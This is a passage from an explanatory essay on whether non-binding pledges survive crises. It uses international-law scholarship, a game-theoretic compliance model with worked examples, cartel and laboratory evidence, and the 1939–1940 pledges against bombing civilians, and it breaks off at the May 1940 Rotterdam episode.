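# Whether non-binding conduct norms hold in a crisis

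## What a non-binding conduct norm is and how a crisis tests it

States and companies often make public promises, which no court can enforce, to refrain from something they are able to do. Governments have made such promises about bombing cities and testing nuclear weapons, and AI companies have made them about the safety of their models. These promises may be easy to keep in quiet times. They are harder to keep when a government is at war and learns that breaking its promise now may win the war. The main penalty for breaking it is the distrust of other governments, which will come later, if at all.

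A *non-binding conduct norm* is a stated rule of behaviour that parties publicly accept without being legally bound by it. A norm that one party adopts alone is usually called a "pledge" or "voluntary commitment". The rule may appear in a joint declaration, an exchange of letters, a president's speech or a company's published policy.

A treaty differs from a non-binding norm in that its parties intend it to bind them under international law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists that works to clarify that law, is trying to define the difference more exactly. In *Non-legally binding international agreements*, Fife (2026) presented the provisional text of the commission's drafting committee, which defines a non-binding agreement as a written one, between states or international organisations, that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law.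 Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants intended. A clause disclaiming legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, though other provisions, such as one on settling disputes, may contradict it. An agreement's title does not determine its status, so a "memorandum of understanding" may be a treaty. The committee left private entities out of its definition, but conduct norms are broader, since a company can also publicly accept a rule and a state can do so alone.

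Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. It can bind a state that never signed or declared anything, whereas a conduct norm applies only to those who have accepted it.

Habit is harder to distinguish from a norm, because the two can look the same from outside. *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (Lipson 1991, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg 2007) draws the distinction using the Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing its own conduct alone. If each state does what suits it best given what the others independently do, behaviour will be regular and predictable even though no state is relying on another. Cooperation begins when each party changes its conduct because it expects the others to change theirs. *Defection*, which means breaking a rule for one's own gain while the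 others still keep it, is possible only once there is cooperation.

### Why parties choose a promise that is cheap to leave

Governments that mean what they promise may still have reasons not to make it binding. Lipson gave four: they may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification (the domestic approval that a treaty needs), to keep the freedom to renegotiate, or to act quickly. Treaties can take years. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete. SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, took seven and then failed to win the approval of the US Senate. Informal bargains can also stay private. During the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States let the Soviet Union know that it expected to remove its own missiles from Turkey, a concession that a ratification debate would have exposed. The oil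 exporters' organisation OPEC keeps its production quotas informal because its members need to change them as the market moves.

These conveniences have drawbacks. A flexible agreement is easier to abandon, as Lipson pointed out, and a government that skips the ratification debate hides how much support the agreement has at home. It also loses the chance to bring together the officials, legislators and private groups who might defend the agreement later.

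Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, dispute part of this account. ("Soft law" is lawyers' term for law-like promises and statements that are not legally binding.) They argue that in most forms of government, no separate legislature can really block a treaty. Even an American president can conclude some binding agreements with simple majorities in Congress, or alone. They also think soft law is not much easier to amend formally, since all the parties may have to agree to new wording under either form. But soft law does reduce the consequences of deviating from the old wording.

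Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations for soft law. One is that some rules only need to be known, and once the parties have settled on a rule, nobody gains by departing from it. A memorandum among 27 states on how to inspect ships in port is an example. Another explanation concerns the non-binding rulings of international tribunals and organisations, which shape how states read binding rules but have little bearing on promises of restraint. A third, which they call the delegation theory, is that states may be unsure whether today's rule will suit them later, and may want to make it easier for an influential state to break with the rule openly and lead the others to a better one.

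Their "loss avoidance" theory bears most directly on crises. Court-ordered damages transfer money from the offender to the victim, but when a state breaks a promise and its reputation suffers, the victim gains nothing, so the penalty is a net loss to the two parties together. Negotiators must weigh this loss across the situations that might arise. In some, both parties would comply whatever the agreement's legal form. In others, a party would comply with a treaty but not with a softer text. In still others, a party would break even a treaty, and the treaty's heavier penalty would do damage without preventing the breach. If the expected damage in those cases outweighs what a treaty would gain by preventing breaches elsewhere, the negotiators do better with the softer text.

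Parties therefore often choose the non-binding form because it is easy to leave, and sometimes because they already foresee circumstances in which one of them will leave regardless. A norm that collapses in wartime may have done roughly what its drafters expected. This does not hold for every norm, since the ship inspectors chose a soft form although nobody expected them to be much tempted to depart from it. Guzman and Meyer also agree with the legal scholar Kal Raustiala that soft law can often change behaviour more than hard law, because a government may accept more demanding terms if they are not legally binding. Over the years, an ambitious promise that is easy to leave could restrain a state more than a modest one that is hard to leave, so legal form alone is a poor guide to how firm a promise is.

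### What can still keep a party to its word

The *temptation* is what a party gains immediately by defecting rather than complying. Several forces work against it, and most apply to both binding and non-binding promises.

*Reputational cost* is what a party loses later because others trust it less after a breach. Lipson compares reputation to a bond that a state posts as security for its promises. The loss is smaller when nobody witnesses the breach, or when the breach looks excusable because the rule was vague or someone else had broken it first. It is also smaller for governments that have no good reputation to lose, or no plans that require one. Lipson found that nineteenth-century states that had defaulted on their debts moved to settle them when they were thinking of borrowing again. Guzman and Meyer note an unresolved dispute over whether a bad reputation in one field carries over to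 others, and whether it attaches to the state or only to the government of the day. If it attaches only to the government, a leader about to leave office has less reason to protect it.

Because this reputational loss comes later, how much it matters depends on the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's payoff counts today. At 0.9 a party values a loss next year almost as much as a loss now, and at 0.2 it hardly cares. A simple inequality relates the discount factor to the temptation and the reputational loss.

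*Reciprocity* means responding to another party's breach by ceasing to comply oneself. Guzman and Meyer credit it with the century-long success of the 1909 boundary waters treaty between the United States and Canada, because each side knew that if it violated the treaty, the other would too. Reciprocity works less well when the injured parties would not want to stop complying. For example, a government is unlikely to start punishing its citizens under retroactive laws because a foreign government has done so, and the foreign government would hardly care if it did. Reciprocity also does not help once one party's interests have changed so much that it prefers to have no rule at all.

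Retaliation goes further than withdrawing one's own compliance, because the injured party imposes a punishment, such as a trade sanction, at some loss to itself. In a large group, every member would rather have another do the punishing. Withdrawing compliance and retaliating both depend on somebody noticing the breach, as does most of the harm to the violator's reputation. *Verification* is the means of checking whether another party complies.

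Domestic opinion can also restrain a leader, even when the promise has no legal standing. The Senate never approved SALT II, but in 1984 Congress declared that the United States should not undermine existing agreements on offensive strategic arms, at least until that treaty's intended expiry in December 1985, provided that the Soviet Union did the same. Lipson recorded the episode in the notes to *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991). It qualifies his argument about skipped ratification debates, because legislators took up an agreement that had never gone through one.

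Habit can also support a norm, though the two are distinct, as noted above. Once a rule has entered standing orders and training, people follow it without having to decide to, and breaking it takes an order. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in a 1993 article that Simmons and Steinberg also reprint, argued that departures from treaties very often do not come from a deliberate calculation of advantage. They defended the working assumption that states have a propensity to comply. That propensity may not survive when the stakes are very high.

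Parties sometimes supplement these forces with devices of their own. An *escape clause* lets a party suspend a rule under stated conditions without being counted as breaking it. The postwar trade agreement GATT had one for industries harmed by a surge of imports. A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, meant to reduce misreading between rivals. It addresses the danger that a party breaks a rule because it wrongly believes the other side already has.

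### What counts as a crisis test

A *crisis* is a period in which war, the threat of war or a sudden change in a competition sharply raises the temptation to break a norm. Lipson explained why all international agreements should be weakest then. When governments look far ahead, they value even the distant benefits of a good reputation. When war or economic collapse is near, they discount those benefits heavily, while the gain from breaking an agreement is immediate and tangible. A crisis can therefore both raise the temptation and lower the discount factor. Lipson saw a paradox in states using treaties to seal partnerships for war, when those treaties are least reliable.

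An episode is a fair test of a norm if it meets three conditions. First, the parties must have stated the rule beforehand, in words clear enough that a breach can be recognised. Otherwise an observer can read almost any rule into what they later did. Second, the temptation to break the rule must have risen after they stated it. Third, their conduct must be observable, at least to historians afterwards if not to rivals at the time.

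Long compliance in peacetime fails the second condition, so it proves little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, whose 1996 article is also in the collection by Simmons and Steinberg, accepted that states generally comply with their regulatory treaties. But they argued that compliance is often high because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The same must be true of many non-binding rules. A state without bombers can keep a promise not to bomb cities for decades, and its record will look the same as that of a state that had bombers and a reason to use them but held back.

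Crises are not a perfect test either. A norm that calms rivals may prevent the crisis that would have tested it, and such successes leave few traces, so a study confined to crises will tend to underrate these norms. Restraint in a crisis also doesn't prove that the norm worked, because a government may hold its fire for fear of retaliation in kind, without considering its promise. Crediting the norm therefore requires some evidence of what the decision-makers weighed, from minutes, diaries or the timing of their orders.

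Norms fail in four main ways. In an *open breach*, a party openly breaks the rule while the rule still stands. In a *quiet breach*, it hides the violation and hopes the others will keep complying. Guzman and Meyer describe such a party as weighing its short-term gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. In a *formal withdrawal*, the party announces that it no longer accepts the rule. In a *reinterpretation*, it still professes the rule but claims that the rule, properly understood, permits the new conduct.

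Guzman and Meyer's main example of a state publicly shifting a rule in this way does not involve a crisis. The 45-state Nuclear Suppliers Group had non-binding guidelines that ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal for such trade without going to the group first, and in December 2006 Congress changed American law to allow it. Many members objected, but the group acquiesced in September 2008. Unlike a state that cheats in secret, the United States wanted the other members to see its departure from the guidelines and follow it.

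Episodes do not always fit one label. In 1982 President Reagan said that the United States would refrain from undercutting existing strategic arms agreements, including SALT II, as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He later accused the Soviets of flight-testing a type of missile that the treaty prohibited, which they denied. In December 1986 the United States exceeded the treaty's limits by putting another B-52 bomber with cruise missiles into service. It defended this as a sanction for Soviet violations. The Senate had never approved the treaty, which would have expired a year earlier in any case. The US action could be called an open breach, reciprocity, or the end of a rule that had already lapsed. The label affects how much a government's reputation suffers, because other states will judge it less harshly for answering cheating than for cheating. A government under pressure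 therefore has good reason to argue about the label.

Six cases meet the three conditions to differing degrees: the 1939–1940 pledges not to bomb civilians, the 1958–1961 nuclear test moratorium, the rules for warships that meet at sea, the United Nations cyber norms, the pledges on military AI, and AI companies' safety pledges under competition. The cases were chosen to differ in who made the promise and how easily a rival could see a breach, so they can show how norms hold or give way, but not how often they do either.

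## When the cost to reputation outweighs the gain from breaking a promise

Suppose two governments have each promised not to use a certain weapon. Every year, each decides again whether to keep the promise, without knowing what the other will do. If only the current year matters, each government does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both break it than if both keep it. Game theorists call this one-year choice a prisoner's dilemma. The governments may act differently if they expect to face each other again next year.

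### The compliance condition

Suppose each government earns c = 3 in a year when both comply and p = 1 in a year when both breach. If only one breaches, it earns t = 5 and the other earns 0. The numbers represent whatever the governments value. The temptation to breach is t − c = 2.

The cost of a breach depends on how the other side responds. Suppose it never complies again, so that both earn 1 in every later year. Economists call this response a "grim trigger". The violator then loses c − p = 2 each year compared with what continued compliance would have brought. With a discount factor of d = 0.8, next year's loss counts as 1.6 today, the following year's as 1.28, and so on. The endless series adds up to d(c − p)/(1 − d), which is 8. A government does at least as well by complying if

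t − c ≤ d(c − p)/(1 − d).

The rule holds because the gain from breaking it, 2, is less than the loss to reputation, 8. Comparing the total present value of each choice gives the same result, since compliance is worth 15 and a breach is worth 9.

Now a war breaks out unexpectedly, and using the weapon alone would be worth t = 15 this year. The temptation rises to 12 while the later loss stays at 8, so the government breaks its promise, as it would at any t above 11.

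The same condition gives the lowest discount factor at which a government complies, (t − c)/(t − p). That minimum is 0.5 in the quiet year and about 0.86 in the crisis. Two governments with discount factors of 0.6 and 0.9 could therefore behave identically in peacetime, but only the second would comply in the crisis.

When governments would lose more from a damaged reputation than they would gain by breaking a promise, lasting compliance is possible but not guaranteed. If each government expects the other to break its promise, each does best to break its own, however much it cares about the future. A public declaration can help even without legal force, because each government then knows that the other intends to start by complying.

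Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, found few if any cases in which states punished a violation by ending a treaty and refusing ever to make a similar one. They gave the example of oil producers who agree to abandon their quotas for good if any member overproduces. One member then overproduces because its leader needs money to put down a rebellion. After some years of unrestricted production, all of them would gain by restoring the quotas, so nobody should have believed the original threat. Downs and Jones also argued that the burden of complying varies over time, and that states may prefer an agreement that lets each of them lapse occasionally to one that always forces them to comply.

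In quiet years, a penalty milder than permanent breakdown is enough to deter a violation. The violator would lose 1.6 + 1.28 = 2.88 over two years of breakdown, which is more than the gain of 2 from breaking the promise. One year of breakdown would not be enough, because the loss would be only 1.6. In the crisis, even permanent breakdown is too small a loss to deter a violation, so a milder, more realistic penalty would make breaking the promise more attractive.

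### When both sides expect the rule to fail in a crisis

The war in this example came as a surprise, but governments know that crises happen. Suppose that a crisis comes with probability q each year, and that both sides expect the rule to end at the first one, with each earning 1 from then on. They have good reason to expect this, since a temptation of 12 exceeds the largest loss that either can inflict on the other. The rule need not collapse at once, even though each side expects the other to break it eventually, because a government that breaks its promise today loses the rule's benefits in the quiet years before the crisis, and there may be many of them.

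Compliance now brings the extra 2 in a later year only if no crisis has happened by then. The chance of no crisis is 1 − q over the next year, (1 − q)² over the next two, and so on. The discount factor therefore shrinks from d to r = d(1 − q), and governments comply in peacetime if the later loss from breaking the rule, 2r/(1 − r), is at least the gain of 2. With a crisis chance of 0.1, r is 0.72 and the loss is 5.14, so both governments keep the rule. With a chance of 0.4, r is 0.48 and the loss is 1.85, so the rule fails even before a crisis. The threshold is q = 0.375, at which the first crisis comes after 2.7 years on average.

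A norm that everyone expects to fail in wartime can still restrain governments in peacetime, unless crises are frequent. Its collapse in a war doesn't show that it achieved nothing before. If governments come to expect frequent crises, the norm may fail even in a year when breaking it is no more tempting than usual.

Whether the rule holds also depends heavily on what the two sides expect after the crisis. Complying in a quiet year is worthwhile when the loss from a breach is at least 2. If both sides expect to suspend the rule for the crisis year and then return to it, the loss from a peacetime breach is 8(1 − q), where q is the chance of a crisis, so the rule holds in quiet years as long as q is no more than 0.75. An escape clause would write such a suspension into the rule. The table compares the two expectations.

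| Chance of a crisis each year | Later loss if the rule ends at the first crisis | Later loss if the rule resumes after each crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.1 | 5.14 | 7.20 |
| 0.2 | 3.56 | 6.40 |
| 0.375 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.85 | 4.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

A crisis can also make a government care less about the future. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, gave the example of a dictator who cares about his country's reputation because he expects to rule indefinitely, until domestic opposition threatens to end his rule soon. If such a ruler had a discount factor of 0.8 and now thinks he has an even chance of lasting the year, his discount factor falls to 0.4. He then loses only 1.33 from permanent breakdown, so he breaks the rule even at the ordinary temptation of 2.

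The two effects can also break the rule together when neither would alone. In a milder crisis, a one-sided breach might be worth 9, which makes the temptation 6. At a discount factor of 0.8, the loss is still 8 and the rule holds. If the crisis also lowers the discount factor to 0.7, the loss falls to 4.67 and the rule breaks.

### Loosening a rule to save it

Parties that foresee trouble can also agree to demand less of each other while it lasts. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, a working paper they published as an article in 1986, model this for firms that keep prices high through an unspoken understanding. Every firm learns how strong demand is at the start of a period, and then all of them set prices at once. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, but the penalty is a permanent return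 to full competition, in which profits vanish. The penalty depends on expected future demand, while the gain from undercutting grows with current demand. The gain is therefore greatest in booms, and in a large enough boom it exceeds the penalty.

Suppose two firms would each lose 30 if all future cooperation ended. In an ordinary period, each earns 20 by cooperating and could earn nearly 40 by undercutting the other. That gain of 20 is less than the loss of 30, so neither does it. In a boom, each could earn 50 by cooperating, but undercutting would gain another 50, which is more than the loss. The firms therefore lower the agreed price until each earns only 30, giving up 20. Undercutting now gains no more than the 30 it would lose them, so the understanding holds.

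Rotemberg and Saloner also considered firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive price. These firms compete during large booms, because each expects the others to, and cooperate again afterwards. Since they earn less in booms, they have less to lose from a permanent breakdown in cooperation, so they can cooperate under fewer conditions than firms that can adjust their price. Cooperation is also harder when there are more firms or when firms put less weight on future profits.

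Governments could do something similar with a conduct norm. Suppose that in a crisis year they fall back on a weaker rule, under which each earns 2 by complying and a lone violator earns 9. The gain from violating drops from 12 to 7. If the probability of a crisis is 0.1, the loss from permanent breakdown is 7.6, which exceeds that gain, so both sides keep the weaker rule. At a probability of 0.4, the loss is only 6.4, and they do not. This approach requires a rule that can be partly relaxed. Governments can shorten a list of forbidden targets, but it is harder to see how they could partly keep a promise never to test a bomb. Outsiders may also struggle to distinguish a loosening that both sides accept from one side's self-serving reinterpretation.

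The evidence on real cartels is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner cited price wars among American railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s that came when demand was high. They also cited cement prices, which tended to move against the business cycle. Most economists at the time believed that price wars happened in recessions. A 1984 theory by Edward Green and Robert Porter supports this older view for markets where firms cannot observe one another. When its price falls, a firm in such a market cannot tell whether demand is weak or a partner is cheating. All the firms must respond to low prices anyway, or cheating would go unpunished, so a slump can start a price war although nobody has cheated. The theory suggests that a norm whose breaches are hard to see could collapse even when nobody has broken it.

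Rotemberg and Saloner's result also depends on their assumption that current demand doesn't help firms predict future demand. Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger showed in 1997 that the result reverses under some other patterns of demand. The assumption fits wars poorly because they often last for several years.

### A laboratory test

Cartels are illegal and rarely leave good records, so these theories are hard to test on real firms. Rojas, in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, tested them on 288 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2008. A computer randomly matched the students into pairs that stayed together for the whole game. Each pair played 30 rounds and then continued until a random draw stopped the game, which happened after round 33. Before starting, each student could send their partner one message from a menu, which included an offer to cooperate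 in every round and a threat never to cooperate again after a single breach.

In every round, both students chose between low output, which meant cooperating, and high output. Demand was high with a probability of 20%, medium with 60% and low with 20%, and it determined how much money was at stake. In half of the sessions, a high-demand round paid each student 26 if both cooperated and 12.5 if both defected, while a student who defected alone received 43. The temptation to defect was therefore 17, more than the future loss of 15.96 at a discount factor of 0.75, so cooperation should have failed in these rounds. It should have survived in medium and low demand, where the temptation was only 5 and 1.4 respectively. In the other half, Rojas made cooperation more rewarding. The temptation in high demand fell to 12 and the future loss rose to 21.9, so cooperation could be sustained at every level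 of demand.

When students knew the demand before choosing, their choices roughly matched what Rotemberg and Saloner would predict. In the sessions where defecting was worthwhile when demand was high, both students cooperated in 42% of high-demand rounds, 52% of medium-demand rounds and 58% of low-demand rounds. In the sessions where it was not worthwhile, the shares were 65%, 70% and 76%, and the differences between demand levels were statistically much weaker.

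These differences are only of degree, since many pairs cooperated when theory implied they should not, and many failed to cooperate when they could have. The margin between 17 and 15.96 is narrow, so a stronger temptation might have produced a sharper fall. Rojas compared the theory's forecast for the first set of sessions with a guess that both students would always cooperate. The forecast was right 54% of the time and the guess 51%, and he described the support for the theory as not overwhelming.

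Behavior after a high-demand round also bears on the earlier question of whether a rule ends or resumes. Overall cooperation appeared to recover as soon as demand fell, so some students seem to have treated a defection under strong temptation as a temporary lapse. But when Rojas fitted single strategies to the individual choices, permanent punishment fitted best, so the students evidently differed in how forgiving they were.

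Rojas then ran a version in which the students learned the level of demand only after choosing. Joint cooperation rose from 51% to 59% of rounds in the sessions with the stronger temptation and stayed at 71% in the others. The compliance condition may explain this. A student who doesn't know the demand faces the average temptation, which was 6.68 in the first set of sessions, well below the future loss. The student also can't save the defection for the most profitable round.

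In another version, the students never learned the level of demand. A student who cooperated and earned 2.10 could not tell whether the partner had cooperated in a weak market or cheated in a normal one. Joint cooperation fell to 31% and 41% of rounds. Hiding the partner's conduct reduced cooperation far more than hiding the temptation did. The students earned about $25 to $36 a session on average, and no partner could ruin them, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of how governments behave in a war.

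### How much reputation adds to the penalty

In the example of the two governments, only the partner penalizes a breach. The violator may also lose reputation with everyone else who hears of it. In the crisis, the temptation is 12 and the loss from the partner's response is 8, so a further loss of 4 would be enough to save the rule. Scholars disagree about whether the loss of reputation can be that large when security is at stake. Most of them write about treaties, but Downs and Jones note that reputation also matters to diplomacy outside formal treaty law.

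Andrew Guzman's influential 2002 article, *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law*, argues that when a state breaks its word, others exclude it from later agreements or demand more from it in return for joining. Guzman concluded that this loss is too small to matter much when the stakes are very high. On this view, law matters most when the stakes are modest. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, quotes him as judging the laws of war, territorial limits and arms agreements "unlikely to be affected by international law".

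Guzman developed the theory in a 2008 book, *How International Law Works*. In it, a state complies if the gain to its reputation exceeds everything else it could gain from a violation. Guzman writes that a reputation for compliance puts "a thumb on the scale". Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, points out how many exceptions the book allows. Important security interests may outweigh reputation, and a pariah state has little reputation left to lose. A government may also care more about looking tough than reliable, and may even break a rule to impress an opponent.

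In an earlier article, *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), Lipson built on the work of the political scientist Robert Jervis, observing that cooperation is easiest when a state will not suffer greatly if others cheat but will suffer heavily in the long run if cooperation ends. He thought these conditions were more common in economic affairs than in security. A country that keeps its tariffs low while a partner raises them loses some exports, but one that disarms while a rival secretly arms may lose a war. Lipson also noted that it is often hard to monitor compliance with security agreements. As each superpower came to fear a pre-emptive strike by the other, cooperation on strategic weapons became more difficult "precisely when it is most needed".

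The compliance condition leaves out this danger because it assumes each government is sure the other will comply this year, so the exploited side's payoff does not appear in it. If a government instead suspects that the other is about to breach, its best choice depends on that payoff. With the quiet-year numbers and a payoff of 0 for the exploited side, it still does better to comply as long as the chance of a breach is below 86%. If being exploited means a loss of 50, as it might in a surprise attack, it does better to breach first once the chance exceeds about 11%, even though the temptation and the discount factor are unchanged. In security affairs, a modest suspicion can therefore be enough to end a rule that both sides would prefer to keep.

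Downs and Jones doubt that breaking one agreement does much harm to a state's reputation under unrelated ones. If every breach damaged a state's standing everywhere, they argue, states would comply more often than they do, and would not be reliable under some agreements and unreliable under others. Other governments have reason to trust the violator less only under agreements where the same kind of pressure affects the burden of complying, and which the violator values no more than the one it broke. The United States was behind on its United Nations dues while paying its NATO bills, and officials in each organisation judged it by its conduct towards them. The NATO allies quarrelled over banana imports while acting together against Yugoslavia. When a small Haitian force turned American troops away from Port-au-Prince, an American official lamented the blow to his country's credibility, but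 Downs and Jones think German officials would never have thought to doubt the American guarantee to Germany as a result.

If Downs and Jones are right, breaking a minor promise does little harm to a government's reputation, since others will not infer that it would break an important one. Others might see a promise as minor because the government deliberately left it non-binding. Downs and Jones's argument also implies that reputation protects strong states better than weak ones, because others value their relations with strong states more. Unlike Guzman, Downs and Jones expect reputation to help most in trade and security, because recessions and wars put pressure on many agreements at once, and least in environmental and human rights agreements.

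Brewster's objection is about whether a reputation belongs to the state or to the government of the day. Even if it belongs to the state, a leader who counts only the next two years would put the loss from a permanent breakdown in the example at 2.88 rather than 8. Foreign observers may also expect a new government to behave differently, in which case they learn less from an old breach. If they instead attribute the breach to lasting features of the state, a single leader can do little to repair the damage, so reputation gives that leader little reason to comply.

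Brewster also questioned whether Guzman's theory can be tested. In 2002 the United States raised its steel tariffs in breach of World Trade Organization rules. One could argue that this damaged American credibility in every field, or only in trade in politically sensitive goods, and the theory would fit either claim. If analysts can decide after the event how much reputational harm was at stake, they can explain any compliance or breach. Brewster still accepted that reputation has some effect.

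Blandford replied that these scholars had left out the most serious consequence of breaking a security commitment. Other states may care less that the violator is an unreliable treaty partner than that it has become dangerous. He argued that a broken security commitment acts as a focal point, a term from game theory for something conspicuous enough for people to coordinate around. The breach draws attention to the underlying act, suggests that the violator no longer accepts limits, and makes it easier for other states to respond together. They may form hostile alliances, arm themselves, or refuse informal help such as military bases, overflight rights and votes at the United Nations. Blandford argued that Soviet violations of wartime agreements with the Allies helped cement an alliance system favourable to the United States at the start of the Cold War.

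Such losses could easily exceed the missing 4 in the example. Some may come sooner than exclusion from a future treaty, so even a short-sighted government might take them into account. Blandford answered Brewster's point about changing governments by observing that the real decision-makers in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had stayed much the same for a long time.

Blandford's argument is strongest where the rule draws a clear line and some important states have not yet taken sides. A government already at war with its main rivals has less to fear from alarming them. His claim concerns legal commitments, though a precisely worded political declaration might draw an equally visible line. He accepts that arming or using force is threatening in itself, so it is hard to tell how much of other states' reaction is due to the broken promise. He also concedes that states find it harder to coordinate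 once institutions have decayed so far that a violation reveals little about the violator's intentions.

Sanctions could add to the penalty too, and Thompson believes that Guzman underestimated them. Thompson modelled a powerful state that decides whether to punish a violator while other states support or oppose it. If it expects support, it imposes sanctions when the breach hurts it more than the sanctions would. If it expects opposition, the harm from the breach must also outweigh the political damage from defying the other states. Supporting sanctions is riskier for those states when the rule is unclear or the violator's conduct is ambiguous. Breaches of vaguely worded norms should therefore lead to fewer sanctions, whatever the norms' legal status.

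### What the model leaves out

The worked example has two players, each acting as a single decision-maker. Adding players generally makes a rule harder to keep, as Rotemberg and Saloner found with firms. Within a government, the people who decide to break a promise may not be the ones who suffer from the loss of reputation. Lipson noted in 1984 that separate bureaucracies manage a state's part in different international arrangements. He thought this strengthened cooperation over time within each field but weakened the connections between fields, which is consistent with Downs and Jones's claim that states have several reputations.

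The example also assumes that the other side sees every breach. If others discover only some breaches, the expected loss in a quiet year is 8 multiplied by the chance of discovery, so compliance is worthwhile as long as that chance is at least 25%. In the milder crisis, with a temptation of 6, the chance must be at least 75%. Verification that is good enough in peacetime may therefore be too weak in a crisis, even if inspectors see as much as before.

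Finally, the model assumes that both players know each other's payoffs. Governments can only estimate how much a rival would gain from a breach, and the rival has reason to mislead them. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which the value of cheating changes from round to round and only one player knows what it is. That player can build trust by keeping its word while little is at stake, then exploit that trust when the stakes are high. A long record of compliance may therefore come from a government that intends to keep its promise in a crisis, or from one that is waiting until it has enough to gain from breaking it.

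## The pledges not to bomb civilians, 1939–1940

In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany each promised to bomb only military targets. Within a year German aircraft were setting fire to London, and by February 1942 the British government had made the morale of German civilians the main target of its bombers. The governments had stated their rule in public, the war then gave them much more to gain by breaking it, and historians have since read much of what both sides wrote in private.

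### What stood on paper

Three texts dealt specifically with bombing from the air, and none was binding. The oldest was a code that a commission of jurists from six countries drew up at The Hague in the winter of 1922–23. It would have prohibited bombing meant to terrorise civilians, and it listed the targets that aircraft could attack, such as troops, depots, arms factories and military supply lines. Behind the front, airmen were not to attack even these targets if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. No government ratified the code. The 1907 Hague regulations on land warfare did bind the main powers and forbade them to bombard undefended towns. But the drafters had mostly had sieges in mind, and the regulations gave little guidance on bombing a factory district far behind the front.

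On 30 September 1938, after the bombing of cities in Spain and China, the Assembly of the League of Nations unanimously adopted a resolution with three principles. Intentional bombing of civilians was illegal, airmen had to aim at identifiable military objectives, and they must not hit nearby civilians through negligence. The Assembly offered these principles as a basis for regulations that states had yet to write. Its resolutions could not create law even for the League's members, and Germany had left the League in 1933.

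The third text is an appeal that US President Franklin Roosevelt made on the day Germany invaded Poland. Roosevelt (1939), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, the telegram that carried the appeal to London, asked every government at war to declare publicly that it would "under no circumstances" bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities from the air, on the understanding that all its opponents would observe the same rule. The same message went to Paris, Rome, Berlin and Warsaw. The United States was neutral, and Roosevelt threatened no penalties.

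Sallagar (1969) quotes the main replies in *The Road to Total War*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force. Britain and France announced that they had ordered their commanders to bombard only "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word", whether by air, sea or artillery. Hitler expressed his "unqualified agreement" and claimed that he had always favoured sparing non-military objectives. Each side made its promise conditional on the other's conduct.

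Roosevelt had named the people and places that aircraft should spare, but the governments replied by naming what they would still attack. The British and French wording was strict enough to rule out attacks on most factories, but Hitler's was not, and nobody defined a military objective.

### Poland and the quiet winter in the west

Reports that German aircraft were bombing Polish towns began on the first day of the war. On 14 September the American ambassador to Poland cabled that he could explain many of the attacks only as a deliberate attempt to terrorise civilians. Poland's president sent a similar account. In his *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians* (1939), dated 18 September, Roosevelt wrote that the reports had deeply shocked him, because the replies to his appeal had led the world to expect something else. He hoped that all the governments at war would renew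 their orders against bombing civilians, but again mentioned no penalty.

German artillery and aircraft then destroyed a substantial part of Warsaw, which surrendered on 27 September. Germany justified the bombing as an attack on a defended fortress, and in 1942 Hitler still insisted that he had first asked the city five times to capitulate. This argument reinterpreted the promise, whose vague wording made the argument hard to refute. Asher Lee, a wartime British intelligence officer whom Sallagar cites, later concluded that the German air force had not deliberately attacked non-military targets in Poland. Sallagar is less sure about Warsaw, whose defenders were cut off and running out of supplies when the heavy raids began. But hardly anyone in the west gave Germany the benefit of the doubt in 1939.

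Britain continued to comply, although many in the Royal Air Force (RAF) thought that Germany's conduct in Poland had released them from the promise. Britain would have stopped if the promises had worked as a simple bargain. On 7 September the RAF's director of plans had already suggested striking at Germany while its forces were busy in the east. The government refused, and until the following spring RAF bombers dropped only leaflets on the German mainland.

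Sallagar attributes this restraint mainly to practical calculation. Before the war, the British Air Staff had estimated that German bombers might kill or seriously injure 165,000 civilians in the first 24 hours. Britain began the war with only 140 serviceable, crewed bombers suited to attacking the Continent from British bases, and heavy losses could have crippled the force before it had grown. The French generals opposed anything that might bring German bombers over French towns. Ministers also did not want to be blamed for starting the bombing of civilians. Sallagar could not separate their concern for humanity from their concern for British cities, since both were reasons to wait.

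In October 1939 the Cabinet decided that Britain should not be the first to "take the gloves off" while its air force remained weaker than Germany's. In effect, it also privately set exceptions to Britain's pledge. It would consider attacks on anything beyond strictly military objectives unjustified only until Germany killed large numbers of civilians from the air in an Allied country or invaded Belgium. If Germany took action that threatened to be decisive, Britain would use its bombers in whatever way promised decisive results.

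Hitler had different reasons to wait. He saw aircraft chiefly as support for the army and terror bombing as a final blow against an already beaten enemy. His bombers also lacked good bases for attacking Britain until he conquered the Low Countries and France. After that, he hoped Britain would make peace.

### Rotterdam and the decision of 15 May

Germany invaded Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on 10 May 1940. The same day, Britain and France publicly reserved the right to take "appropriate" action if Germany bombed civilians, and Winston Churchill became prime minister. The invasion of Belgium met one of the Cabinet's conditions for wider bombing. Three days later German forces broke through the French defences at Sedan and threatened a decisive victory, but the Cabinet still hesitated to widen the bombing.

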